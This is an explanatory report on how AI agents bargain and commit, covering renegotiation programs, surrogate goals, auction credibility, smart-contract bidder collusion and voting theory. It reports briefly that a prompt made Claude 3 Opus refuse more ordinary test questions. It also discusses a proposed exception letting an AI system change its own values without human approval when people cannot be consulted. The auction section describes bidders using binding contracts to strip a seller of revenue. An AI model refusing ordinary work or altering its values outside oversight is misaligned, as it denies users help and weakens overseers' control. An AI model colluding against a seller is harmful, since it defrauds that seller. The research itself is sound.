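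If both players get 5 for winning and neither can concede, payments between them are not enough, because every outcome except a crash already has the same total of 6. Instead, they can sell a certificate to an outside bettor before they play and keep the proceeds whatever happens. They agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash, share an outcome worth 6, and pay the certificate's holder 24. This leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a crash. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six will value the certificate at 24/36, or 0.67. At that price, the players' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest possible.

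The scheme works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum now and pay out if they clash. The bettor profits from a clash, so it must have no way of provoking one. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. They must not learn the price until they have played, because it could change what they expect of each other, and they must be able to pay the 24.

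To find out how often such agreements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player. In the table, "changed instructions" refers to Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method. A "fixed outcome" is a single result that both players like at least as well as any result they might reach by default.

| Form of agreement | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain |
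|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Fixed outcome with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Changed instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

When both players must gain, token games with payments are only slightly ahead of changed instructions with payments. Their lead seems much larger without that requirement, but in 71 per cent of the games where they work, only one player can gain, so the other has no reason of its own to sign. Because the payoffs are random, these results are weak evidence of how often real negotiations have a suitable structure.

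Even when both players can gain, they may want different agreements. With token games and payments, this happened in 8.4 per cent of all games. In these cases, if one player got its favourite agreement, the other gained on average less than 9 per cent of the most it could have. Choosing among safe improvements can therefore become a bargaining problem too.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider whether players would choose safe improvements independently, each acting on its own, possibly wrong, beliefs about the other. In their example, two AI assistants fail to arrange a meeting. Meeting at one principal's preferred time is worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. Meeting at a third time is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing to either.

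Their remedy is to wrap each assistant's original program, its default, in a renegotiation program:

```
1  if the other program also renegotiates:
2      work out what the two default programs would do
3      if both programs propose the same improvement on that result:
4          carry out the improvement
5      otherwise:
6          carry out the default action
7  otherwise:
8      run my default program against the other program
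```

If both defaults insist on their preferred times, line 2 detects that no meeting will happen. If both programs propose the third time instead, the principals meet then and get 1 each. If the defaults already reach an efficient agreement, it stands. Similarly, two countries could replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have.

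A player seems to risk nothing by using a renegotiation program, because the program falls back on its default whenever the proposals do not match. This assumes that nobody punishes the player merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, because the program treats an opponent that will not renegotiate exactly as its default would.

But the proposals have to match. If one assistant proposed the third time and the other proposed tossing a coin between the two preferred times, the meeting would again fail. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable results, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient result from the overlap.

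They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to include enough results to guarantee both sides a minimum, which is the lowest payoff that side gets in any efficient outcome. The minimum is 1 each for the meeting and 40 each in the 60/40 game, where a clash would otherwise leave both with nothing. The players can still fail to agree on improvements beyond this minimum.

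The guarantee is weaker when efficient outcomes include very unequal ones. If two parties can divide 100 units in any way, some efficient division leaves each party with nothing, so each party's guaranteed minimum is 0, the same as it would get if talks broke down. The guarantee is most useful where conflict is worse than surrender, as a destructive war may be.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

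A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the retailer unless the retailer leaves a local market. The retailer can give its agent the additional goal of preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money. If the agent cares about this as much as it cares about the adverts, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs the rival the same to carry out and is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the retailer loses nothing.

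The agent has to respond to both threats in almost the same way. If it gave in less readily to threats of burning money, the rival would go back to threatening to run adverts. If it gave in much more readily, the retailer would lose the market more often than before. Exactly equal treatment would give the rival no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so the agent may need to care slightly more about the surrogate goal. The rival must also be able to verify that the agent has this goal.

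Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat. They usually sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

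They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate calls to a model to detect a threat of burning money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
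- **The three-step procedure with fine-tuning** used a model trained specifically to do the rewriting.

The final call in the three-step procedure contains no mention of surrogate goals. A model may be less likely to give in to a threat if it has been told that the threat is harmless to its user.

The test was whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to threats of burning money as often as the unmodified model gave in to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The fine-tuning result comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting in the three-step procedure, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101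 scenarios.

The three-step procedure had the smallest side effects overall. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, the model could stop money from burning, but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the probability that the model would stop the burning by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it did not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

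The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were about two years old when the results appeared, so current models may follow the simple prompt more reliably. The scenarios were also easier than real bargaining, since the model could only give in or refuse and each threat had an obvious harmless counterpart. The experiment did not include an agent making the threats, so it did not test whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead of doing real harm.

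### Would milder conflict lead to higher demands?

Parties may take more risks when a clash would do them less harm. In the 60/40 game, suppose the parties agree that if both demand 60, each will get 40 instead of nothing. A party that demands 60 then gets either 60 or 40, rather than the 40 it would always get by demanding 40. Both have reason to demand 60 every time, and each ends up with 40.

Without the agreement, each party also averages 40 in the mixed equilibrium. The agreement would raise that average to 44.4 if the parties kept demanding 60 only a third of the time, but they demand it more often, which cancels the gain. A party that had expected the other to back down would get 40 instead of 60, so it would refuse the agreement unless it was confident that the other side would not raise its demands.

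The token game for Chicken avoids this problem by keeping a clash bad enough to preserve the original incentives. However, a company may decide how tough to make its negotiating agent long before any token game. If it expects an agreement to make a clash less harmful, it may choose a tougher agent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses two conditions that a party might impose before joining an agreement. Participation independence requires the other side to make the same demands whether or not the party joins. Foreknowledge independence requires the other side to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the party would not join. For example, if the other side demands 60 from everyone, it meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that the party would not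 join. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

DiGiovanni also identifies a flaw in the earlier procedure that guarantees each side a minimum. The procedure offers this minimum even to a program that renegotiates more aggressively, so that program has little to lose. Offering it only if the other side does not bargain harder seems to solve this, but DiGiovanni says researchers still need to check the formal argument. Even then, a party may be unable to verify how the other side would have bargained without the agreement.

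### An improvement on what?

Oesterheld has raised a different objection, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare their agreement with a default in which each country tells its commission to do its best. But a country that can bind its commission could also, for example, order it to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. The agreement is better than the default for both countries, but this does not show that either would prefer it to such an order.

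One reply is to look for changes that improve on any program the parties might have chosen, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do with renegotiation. Nobody then has to defend a particular default, though the result depends on their assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. Another reply is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining. Whoever later sets the agent's demands then dislikes harmless threats as much as real ones, and so has no reason to demand more. Someone who sets the demands first knows that a failed negotiation will do less harm, and may therefore demand more.

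The order of commitments could therefore decide whether a safe improvement remains available. An agent that has already bound itself to an unconditional demand may be unable to renegotiate. A sensible safety rule could also block a safe improvement. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult people, and expects it to add little risk. But the system itself would have to judge whether a change qualified for the exception.

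DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without special encouragement, but worries that hasty commitments by people or earlier systems could rule them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse such commitments, and whether telling them about the alternatives changes their advice. In its researchers' informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even with substantial background material.

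## Designing rules when the designer or the participants can break or make commitments

A marketplace can announce rules for when a supplier and a retailer trade and at what price, instead of leaving them to bargain. Most results in mechanism design assume that the marketplace will follow its own rules and that nobody has made commitments beforehand. Software can undermine both assumptions, since a marketplace's program can adjust a price after reading the bids, and a bidder's program can bind itself before the auction opens.

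### Honest reports and a trustworthy designer

There are unlimited possible sets of rules, but the revelation principle lets theorists study them all at once. For any equilibrium of any set of rules, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcomes, in which participants report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They submit sealed bids, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A direct mechanism could ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each value for them. A bidder with a value of 0.8 gains nothing by reporting 0.6, because the mechanism would then bid 0.3 for it. The bidder could have bid 0.3 in the original auction but preferred 0.4.

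The argument depends on the designer using the reports only in the way it announced. A designer who learns that the bidder's value is 0.8 would rather charge 0.79 than 0.4, and a bidder who expects this will not report honestly.

### The limits of trade between two parties

Even a designer who always keeps its word cannot guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. They proved that if each side can refuse to take part after learning its own value, and there is no outside subsidy, no rules can ensure that the two trade exactly when the buyer values the item more. The theorem applies when the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within each range could occur.

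Suppose the supplier's cost *c* and the retailer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same time. If the retailer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the supplier asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the retailer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.5, the supplier asks for 0.45 and the retailer offers 0.42, so they miss a deal worth 0.2 to them together.

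Neither side states its true value, because each can gain by exaggerating slightly. A supplier that asks for slightly more than its cost gets a better price in every deal that still goes through, and loses only deals that would have earned it almost nothing.

In this equilibrium, the supplier and retailer trade only when the retailer's value exceeds the supplier's cost by at least 1/4. That happens 28 per cent of the time, although trade would be worthwhile half the time. The missed deals are the least valuable, so the expected gain from trade is still 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better in this example under the same conditions. The limit also applies to AI agents, however well they negotiate, unless they can verify each other's private information, as in Di Giovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure scheme.

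An outsider could remove the loss with a subsidy. Whenever the parties trade, the outsider would pay the supplier the retailer's reported value and charge the retailer only the supplier's reported cost. Each side would then receive the whole gain from trade and have no reason to lie. But the outsider would lose 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade, and no smaller subsidy would be enough.

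### Signing before the facts are known

The theorem applies when each party can refuse to take part after learning its own value. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that achieve efficient trade without a subsidy, but a party that knows its value may expect to lose by taking part in them. If the parties sign before they learn their values, each needs to gain only on average across the values it might have.

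In the uniform example, the parties could agree to trade whenever the retailer's reported value is higher than the supplier's reported cost. Whether or not they trade, the retailer pays the supplier

1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2.

If the supplier reports honestly, a retailer that reports a value of *r* gets the goods with probability *r*, and its payment rises by *r*²/2. A retailer whose true value is *v* therefore does best by maximizing *vr* − *r*²/2, which means reporting *r* = *v*. By a similar calculation, the supplier also does best by reporting honestly.

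Before learning its value, each side expects to gain 0.083 under this agreement, compared with 0.070 when they split the difference. But a retailer that learns its value is below about 0.41 expects to lose money and would like to withdraw. The agreement must bind the retailer, or the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies again. Two companies could sign such an agreement to cover a year of orders and leave the individual orders to their agents, but the agreement would fail if an agent could skip the orders it disliked.

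### A seller who cannot promise to hold its price

Commitment also matters to the designer. Suppose a seller has one durable item to sell, either now or in a second and final period. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides value money or goods next period half as much as now (a discount factor of 0.5). A seller that can commit to its prices charges 0.5 in both periods, sells half the time and earns 0.25 on average.

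Without commitment, the seller will want to cut the price after a refusal, because a refusal suggests that the buyer's value is low. If everyone with a value above 0.5 bought at once, the seller would charge 0.25 in the second period. A buyer with a value of 0.6 would then wait, because it would gain 0.1 by buying immediately and 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 by waiting.

The seller's best response is to charge 0.45 now and 0.30 later. A buyer with a value of 0.6 is then indifferent, gaining 0.15 either way. The seller makes an immediate sale 40 per cent of the time and a later one 30 per cent of the time, and earns

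0.4 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.225.

The seller loses a tenth of its revenue because it cannot promise not to cut its price later. The loss disappears if future payoffs are worth nothing, because no buyer will wait. It also disappears if future payoffs are worth as much as present ones, because the seller can wait for the final period, after which it cannot cut the price again.

### Choosing what the designer learns

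The revelation principle breaks down in such cases because an honest report tells the seller exactly how much it could charge later. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, found a replacement for designers who can commit to the current period's rules but not to later ones. In their version, the mechanism must specify what the designer learns as well as who gets what:

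1. The buyer reports its value privately to the mechanism.
2. The mechanism sends the seller a message stating what the seller should now believe about the buyer, such as "any value up to 0.6 is equally likely".
3. The current outcome may depend on that message, but not on any other detail of the report.
4. In the next period, the seller chooses whatever rules suit it best, given that belief.

Doval and Skreta proved that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce any equilibrium outcome the seller could obtain with more complicated communication. As usual, the buyer must be willing to take part and report honestly. The stated beliefs must also be accurate, and the seller's later choices must be the ones it would want to make at that point.

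A seller can raise its revenue by limiting what it learns about the buyer. Suppose the mechanism sells immediately to buyers with high values, refuses those with low values, and gives those in the middle only a chance of getting the item. If the item remains unsold, the seller cannot tell whether the buyer had a low value or was unlucky, so it has less reason to cut the price. Doval and Skreta found that such rationing can earn more than posted prices when the discount factor is close to 1. Earlier research concluded that posted prices were best, but it considered only mechanisms in which the seller sees the buyer's message.

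Tailoring a deal closely to the buyer therefore helps the seller make sales now, but it also reveals more about the buyer. The seller will be more tempted to use that information later, so the buyer has less reason to trust the seller.

An AI agent might go further and forget what it has learned. In an example from *Conditional Recall*, a customer may want one item on each of two days and values it the same both times. Neither side discounts the future. A seller that remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers put off buying on the first day to avoid the higher price, and the seller earns 0.45. A seller that provably forgets the first day charges 0.5 each time and earns 0.50.

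The customer must be able to verify that the seller has no hidden copy of the record. *Conditional Recall* proposes running the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can prove which code it is running. Researchers have extracted secrets from this hardware by measuring its timing and memory access patterns, so it is not a perfect safeguard.

### Auctioneers who bend the rules

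A designer may also break the current rules if nobody can tell. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. But if the bids are 100 and 60, an auctioneer who takes bids privately can claim that somebody bid 99 and charge the winner 99.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call such a deviation safe, meaning that everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer earns at least as much by following the rules as by any safe deviation. To illustrate the temptation to deviate, they quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

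If only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three.

| Auction | Needs only one round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
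| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by misreporting another bid. But bidders must guess how far below their true values to bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and each bidder can stay in until the price reaches its value.

In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but she might lose the sale. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one drops out at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell to the other for 0.6. If she invents a rival to push the price to 0.7, the remaining bidder will pay it with probability only 3/4, so her expected revenue is 0.525. She can't safely push the price to just below the bidder's limit because she hasn't learned that limit, as she would have in a second-price auction.

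The revelation principle fails here too. Akbarpour and Li point out that looking only at direct mechanisms would miss the ascending auction, because direct mechanisms give the auctioneer too much information.

Credibility also depends on whether bidders know the seller's cost. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, found that when they don't, even the revenue-maximizing first-price auction is no longer credible, although the ascending auction still is. The lowest acceptable bid in the first-price auction should depend on the seller's cost, so a seller that has already received one high bid can quote the next bidder a higher minimum and claim that its cost is the reason.

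### A cryptographic way round the conflict

Ascending auctions can be too slow for markets such as online advertising, where an auction must finish in milliseconds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) presents a faster design that uses a cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. Each bidder sends a code that reveals nothing about its bid. The bidder can later prove what the bid was but cannot change it.

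In the first round, the auctioneer collects these codes and forwards all of them to every bidder. In the second, the bidders reveal their bids and the auctioneer forwards those too. Everyone can then check the winner and the price, so the auctioneer cannot invent a bid after seeing the real ones.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders beforehand. Suppose she submits sealed fake bids of 70, 80 and 95, and the real bids turn out to be 90 and 60. She reveals the 70 and the 80 and keeps the 95 sealed. The winner then pays the second-highest revealed bid, which is 80 instead of 60. Restarting the auction whenever a bid stays sealed would not help, because she would already have learned the real bids. Cancelling the auction instead would let any bidder wreck it by not revealing a bid.

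Ferreira and Weinberg solve this by fining every bidder who keeps a bid sealed and giving the money to the winner. In this example, any fine above 20 makes the trick unprofitable. The fine would not deter the auctioneer if she collected it, because she would be paying herself. Bidders must put down deposits in advance, because otherwise an invented bidder could fail to pay.

How well this works depends on how common extremely high bidder values are. If they are rare enough, as in the uniform case, a suitable fine makes the auction fully credible. If they are somewhat more common, the auctioneer may still gain by cheating, but a large enough fine makes that gain as small as the designer likes. For some distributions where they are more common still, no fine is enough, even with only one real bidder. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later researchers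 showed that the auctioneer can use any public broadcast channel and extended the method to some sales of several items.

A first-price auction is also credible only if bidders can commit to paying no more than they bid. If a bidder with a value of 90 bids 45, the auctioneer could say that the bid is losing and ask whether the bidder will pay 60. The bidder would rather accept than lose the item, so its claim that 45 was its limit is not believable. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) drops the assumption that bidders can make this commitment and concludes that the usual first-price auction is credible but not "very credible". Giving bidders the power to bind themselves would solve this problem, but they could also use that power against the seller.

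### A bidder that binds itself first

Wang and Tang (2015), in *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information*, studied a first-price auction in which one of two bidders publicly commits to a rule for how its bid will depend on its value, without revealing that value. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and neither bidder can commit, each bids half its value and expects to gain 0.167.

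Suppose the leader instead commits to bid half the *square* of its value. With a value of 0.4, it bids 0.08 instead of 0.2. The other bidder faces weaker competition, so its best reply is to bid only a third of its value. The leader's expected gain rises to 0.203. With the best rule, it reaches 0.22.

The follower benefits as well. Under the half-the-square rule, its expected gain rises from 0.167 to 0.218, while the seller's expected revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.239. The two bidders push down the price as a cartel would, but without a secret meeting or an agreement to share the profits, because the follower is making its best reply to a rule it can see.

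The best rule also includes a threat. The leader bids nothing when its value is low, but when its value is very high it sometimes bids above that value. The threat discourages the follower from bidding against the leader's middle values. In one of Wang and Tang's examples, the leader gives up the auction 78 per cent of the time and overbids 4 per cent of the time. An AI bidder could make such a rule binding by publishing code that it cannot change.

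### Contracts between bidders

Conditional commitments can do much more damage. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers bidders who can use smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain runs exactly as written. Each bidder's contract can make that bidder's bid depend on the other bidders' contracts.

Suppose two identical items are for sale to three bidders, who each want one item and know that their values are 40, 60 and 100. In an ordinary first-price auction, the two with the highest values each bid just over 40 and win. Suppose the bidder with a value of 100 instead publishes a contract that commits it to bid two cents if the other two commit to bidding one cent, and just over 40 otherwise. If they do, it is sure to win one item, and they tie for the other, which the auctioneer awards at random.

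Both bidders prefer this to the ordinary auction. The bidder with a value of 60 would gain 20 by refusing, but an even chance of getting the item almost free gives them 30 on average. The bidder with a value of 40 would otherwise gain nothing and now gains 20 on average.

The bidder with the lowest value can also lead by threatening to bid just over 60 unless the others comply. It would lose about 20 by carrying out the threat, so the threat works only because the contract is binding. The table gives average payoffs, ignoring the few cents that the bidders pay.

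| | Ordinary auction | Highest-value bidder leads | Lowest-value bidder leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder with value 40** | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **Bidder with value 60** | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| **Bidder with value 100** | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| **Seller** | 80 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the bidder with a value of 100 is worse off than in the ordinary auction. It complies anyway, because if it refused it would have to pay just over 60 to win and would gain only 40.

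In larger auctions, a few bidders with very high values might refuse to enter a lottery, but the leader can win them over by promising each a free item. If values are spread evenly, Landis and Schwartzbach found that the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to about 53 per cent more bidders than items. The attack can succeed even if many bidders are unaware of it. These results are theoretical and assume that bidders know one another's values fairly well and can read one another's contracts.

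The attack defeats several guarantees. The seller loses almost all its revenue even though it has followed every rule, so a credible auction offers no protection. The items may go to the wrong bidders, which lowers the average total value from 160 to 150 or 120 in the example. The attack also works in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is supposed to be a dominant strategy. An honest bid is the best reply to any fixed set of rival bids, but it may not be the best choice when the rivals' bids depend on what the bidder commits to.

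A minimum price limits the seller's loss from the contracts. If the seller in the example accepted no bid below 40, it would collect 80 with or without them. But the seller has to estimate the bidders' values to set the right minimum, and be able to keep it when items go unsold.

Some rules are less vulnerable to prior commitments than others. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines two sale contracts in which a dispute can cost a party its deposit. Both contracts still produce the intended outcome if only one side can bind itself in advance. In one of them, however, a seller can threaten to withhold the goods and so pressure the buyer into raising a false dispute, which costs the buyer its deposit. The other contract adds an outside judge that sometimes makes mistakes. The judge might wrongly punish the seller after a false dispute, so the seller no longer gains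 from provoking one. A designer can therefore test a mechanism by checking whether it still works when participants have already made commitments.

### Who counts as a participant?

All these results take the list of participants as given. If software can copy itself, the designer must also decide whether a copy is a new participant and who must keep its commitments. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that human institutions bundle identity, skill, ownership, duties and the right to payment because a person cannot be copied. For AI agents, a designer can assign each of these separately.

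They simulated a market in which 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software completed 64 route-planning tasks. The market treated the copies in one of three ways:

- **New suppliers.** Each copy owns its skill, takes on its own duties and receives its own payments.
- **Licensed capacity.** The original provider keeps the ownership and the payments, while a temporary agent with no account takes on the duty to perform each task and then disappears.
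- **Successors.** Each copy inherits its original's standing commitment but not its money. The original and its copy share one duty for each task, and whichever performs it gets paid.

The software did the same work in all three versions, but the parties that owed the work and received the money differed between versions. Gurney and Morstatter say that the simulation provides no evidence about incentives or efficiency. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a failure.

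Their distinctions affect who can make a commitment in the auctions above and who pays for breaking it. If every copy counts as a new bidder, one owner can submit many bids in the same auction. Ferreira and Weinberg's fine would then deter an owner only if each copy had to put down its own deposit. A temporary agent with no account has nothing to forfeit, so its owner would have to pay the fine. If copies inherit a bidder's commitments, the bidder cannot escape a binding one by handing its business to a copy.

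## Choosing for the group: voting, coalitions and who counts

When two agents negotiate, each can refuse any deal it dislikes. In a larger group, that power would let one agent block a deal that all the others want, so members often agree to accept decisions that some of them oppose. They then need a rule for choosing among the possible agreements.

Suppose the agents of three companies that share a warehouse must choose one of three delivery schedules, A, B or C.

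| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A | B | C |
| **Agent 2** | B | C | A |
| **Agent 3** | C | A | B |

Pareto comparisons can't rank the schedules, because any switch from one to another makes at least one agent worse off. Majority voting between pairs of schedules doesn't produce a winner either, because agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

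Suppose a group must choose between schedules A, B and C, and each would lose a majority vote to one of the others. If the group votes on two at a time and drops the loser, the schedule left out of the first vote wins. For example, C wins if the group votes on A and B first. An agent that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome, even if everybody votes honestly.

### Two impossibility theorems

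Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are more than two options and a fixed, finite group of people. No rule for turning their individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
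2. The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Most other familiar rules fail the fifth, and they often disagree with one another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

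| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Borda count** | An option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| **Instant runoff** | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes pass to those voters' next choices | A, by 12 votes to 11 after C drops out |
| **Ranked pairs** | If the majorities form a cycle, the rule ignores the narrowest one | B, because A's 12–11 win over B no longer counts |

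Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as honest. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that voters will sometimes have reason to lie. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, state the result for at least three options and unrestricted preferences. No rule that picks a winner without using chance can then meet all of these conditions:

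1. Every option wins for some combination of votes.
2. The result does not depend on one voter alone.
3. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting its preferences.

In the Borda count above, for example, one of the nine voters who rank the options BCA could claim to rank them BAC. C would then lose a point and tie with B.

Strategic voting remains a problem when a group chooses a ranking instead of a single winner. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) considers voters who want the group ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. Lederer proves that with at least five options and an even number of voters, no strategy-proof rule both treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences. The proof was found with a computer's help and checked by a second program.

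### Ways round the theorems

Neither theorem applies to a choice between two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. With more options, the group may still avoid the problems the theorems describe if its members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as from early to late delivery, and each agent likes options less the further they are from its favourite. With an odd number of agents, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the median agent's favourite wins.

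Choosing the median is also strategy-proof. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people's honest ratings of a chatbot's response are 3, 6 and 6. If the system uses the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they want, by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whether they report 3 or 0.

Payments offer another way out, provided that agents value money in proportion to its amount. Agents can then express in money how strongly they prefer an option, which rankings leave out. Suppose schedule A is worth 30 more than B to agent 1, but 10 less to agent 2 and 15 less to agent 3. The group chooses A because it has the higher total value. Agent 1 changed the result and left the others 25 worse off, so it must pay 25 and still gains 5. Agent 2 could get B by claiming a loss of 16 from A, but it would then have to pay 15 to avoid a loss of 10.

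The payment has to go outside the group, because agents 2 and 3 would exaggerate their losses to increase it if they received it. They can also cheat together. If each claims that it would lose 100 if A won, B wins and neither pays, because either claim alone would have been enough for B to win. Neither gains by reporting honestly while the other lies, so they don't need a binding contract to collude.

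### Dividing 100 by majority vote

Selfishness also restricts preferences, but it does not prevent cycles. Suppose three agents divide 100 by majority vote and each cares only about its own share.

| Current division | Proposal that defeats it | Agents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | 1 and 3 |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 50, 50) | 2 and 3 |
| (0, 50, 50) | (40, 60, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| (40, 60, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | 1 and 3 |

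The last proposal is the same as the first, so the cycle can go on forever. No other division would stop it, because whenever one agent has a share, the other two can take it and split it between them. In game theory terms, the core, which is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members, is empty.

A binding contract between agents 1 and 2 to vote for (50, 50, 0) stops the cycle, because agent 3 can no longer persuade either of them to switch. A penalty of more than 50 for breaking the contract is enough, since agent 3 can offer a partner at most 100, a gain of 50. But either of the other pairs could have signed such a contract instead. The first pair to sign gets everything, so each agent has reason to sign quickly and not to hold out for more than half.

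Without a binding contract, agent 3 can still offer agent 1 a division of (60, 0, 40). Agent 1 would gain 10 by accepting, but agent 2 could then offer agent 3 an equal split and leave agent 1 with nothing. A cautious agent 1 might therefore stay with agent 2, while a shortsighted one would leave. If the vote has a deadline, the result may depend on who makes the last offer.

People in a similar position tend to form pairs and split the payoff equally. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), in *Equal division among the few*, had groups of three play a coalition game with an empty core. More than 86 per cent of the coalitions that formed had two members. Members most often split the payoff equally, and did so much more often as they gained experience. Players often rejected proposals to include all three.

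The order of proposals can matter as much as the order of signing. Gersbach and Pachl (2006), in *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, studied three players who make proposals in turn and then vote on all of them. In every equilibrium, the first player offers the whole cake to the second, who offers it all back to the first. The third player can then share the cake with either of the other two.

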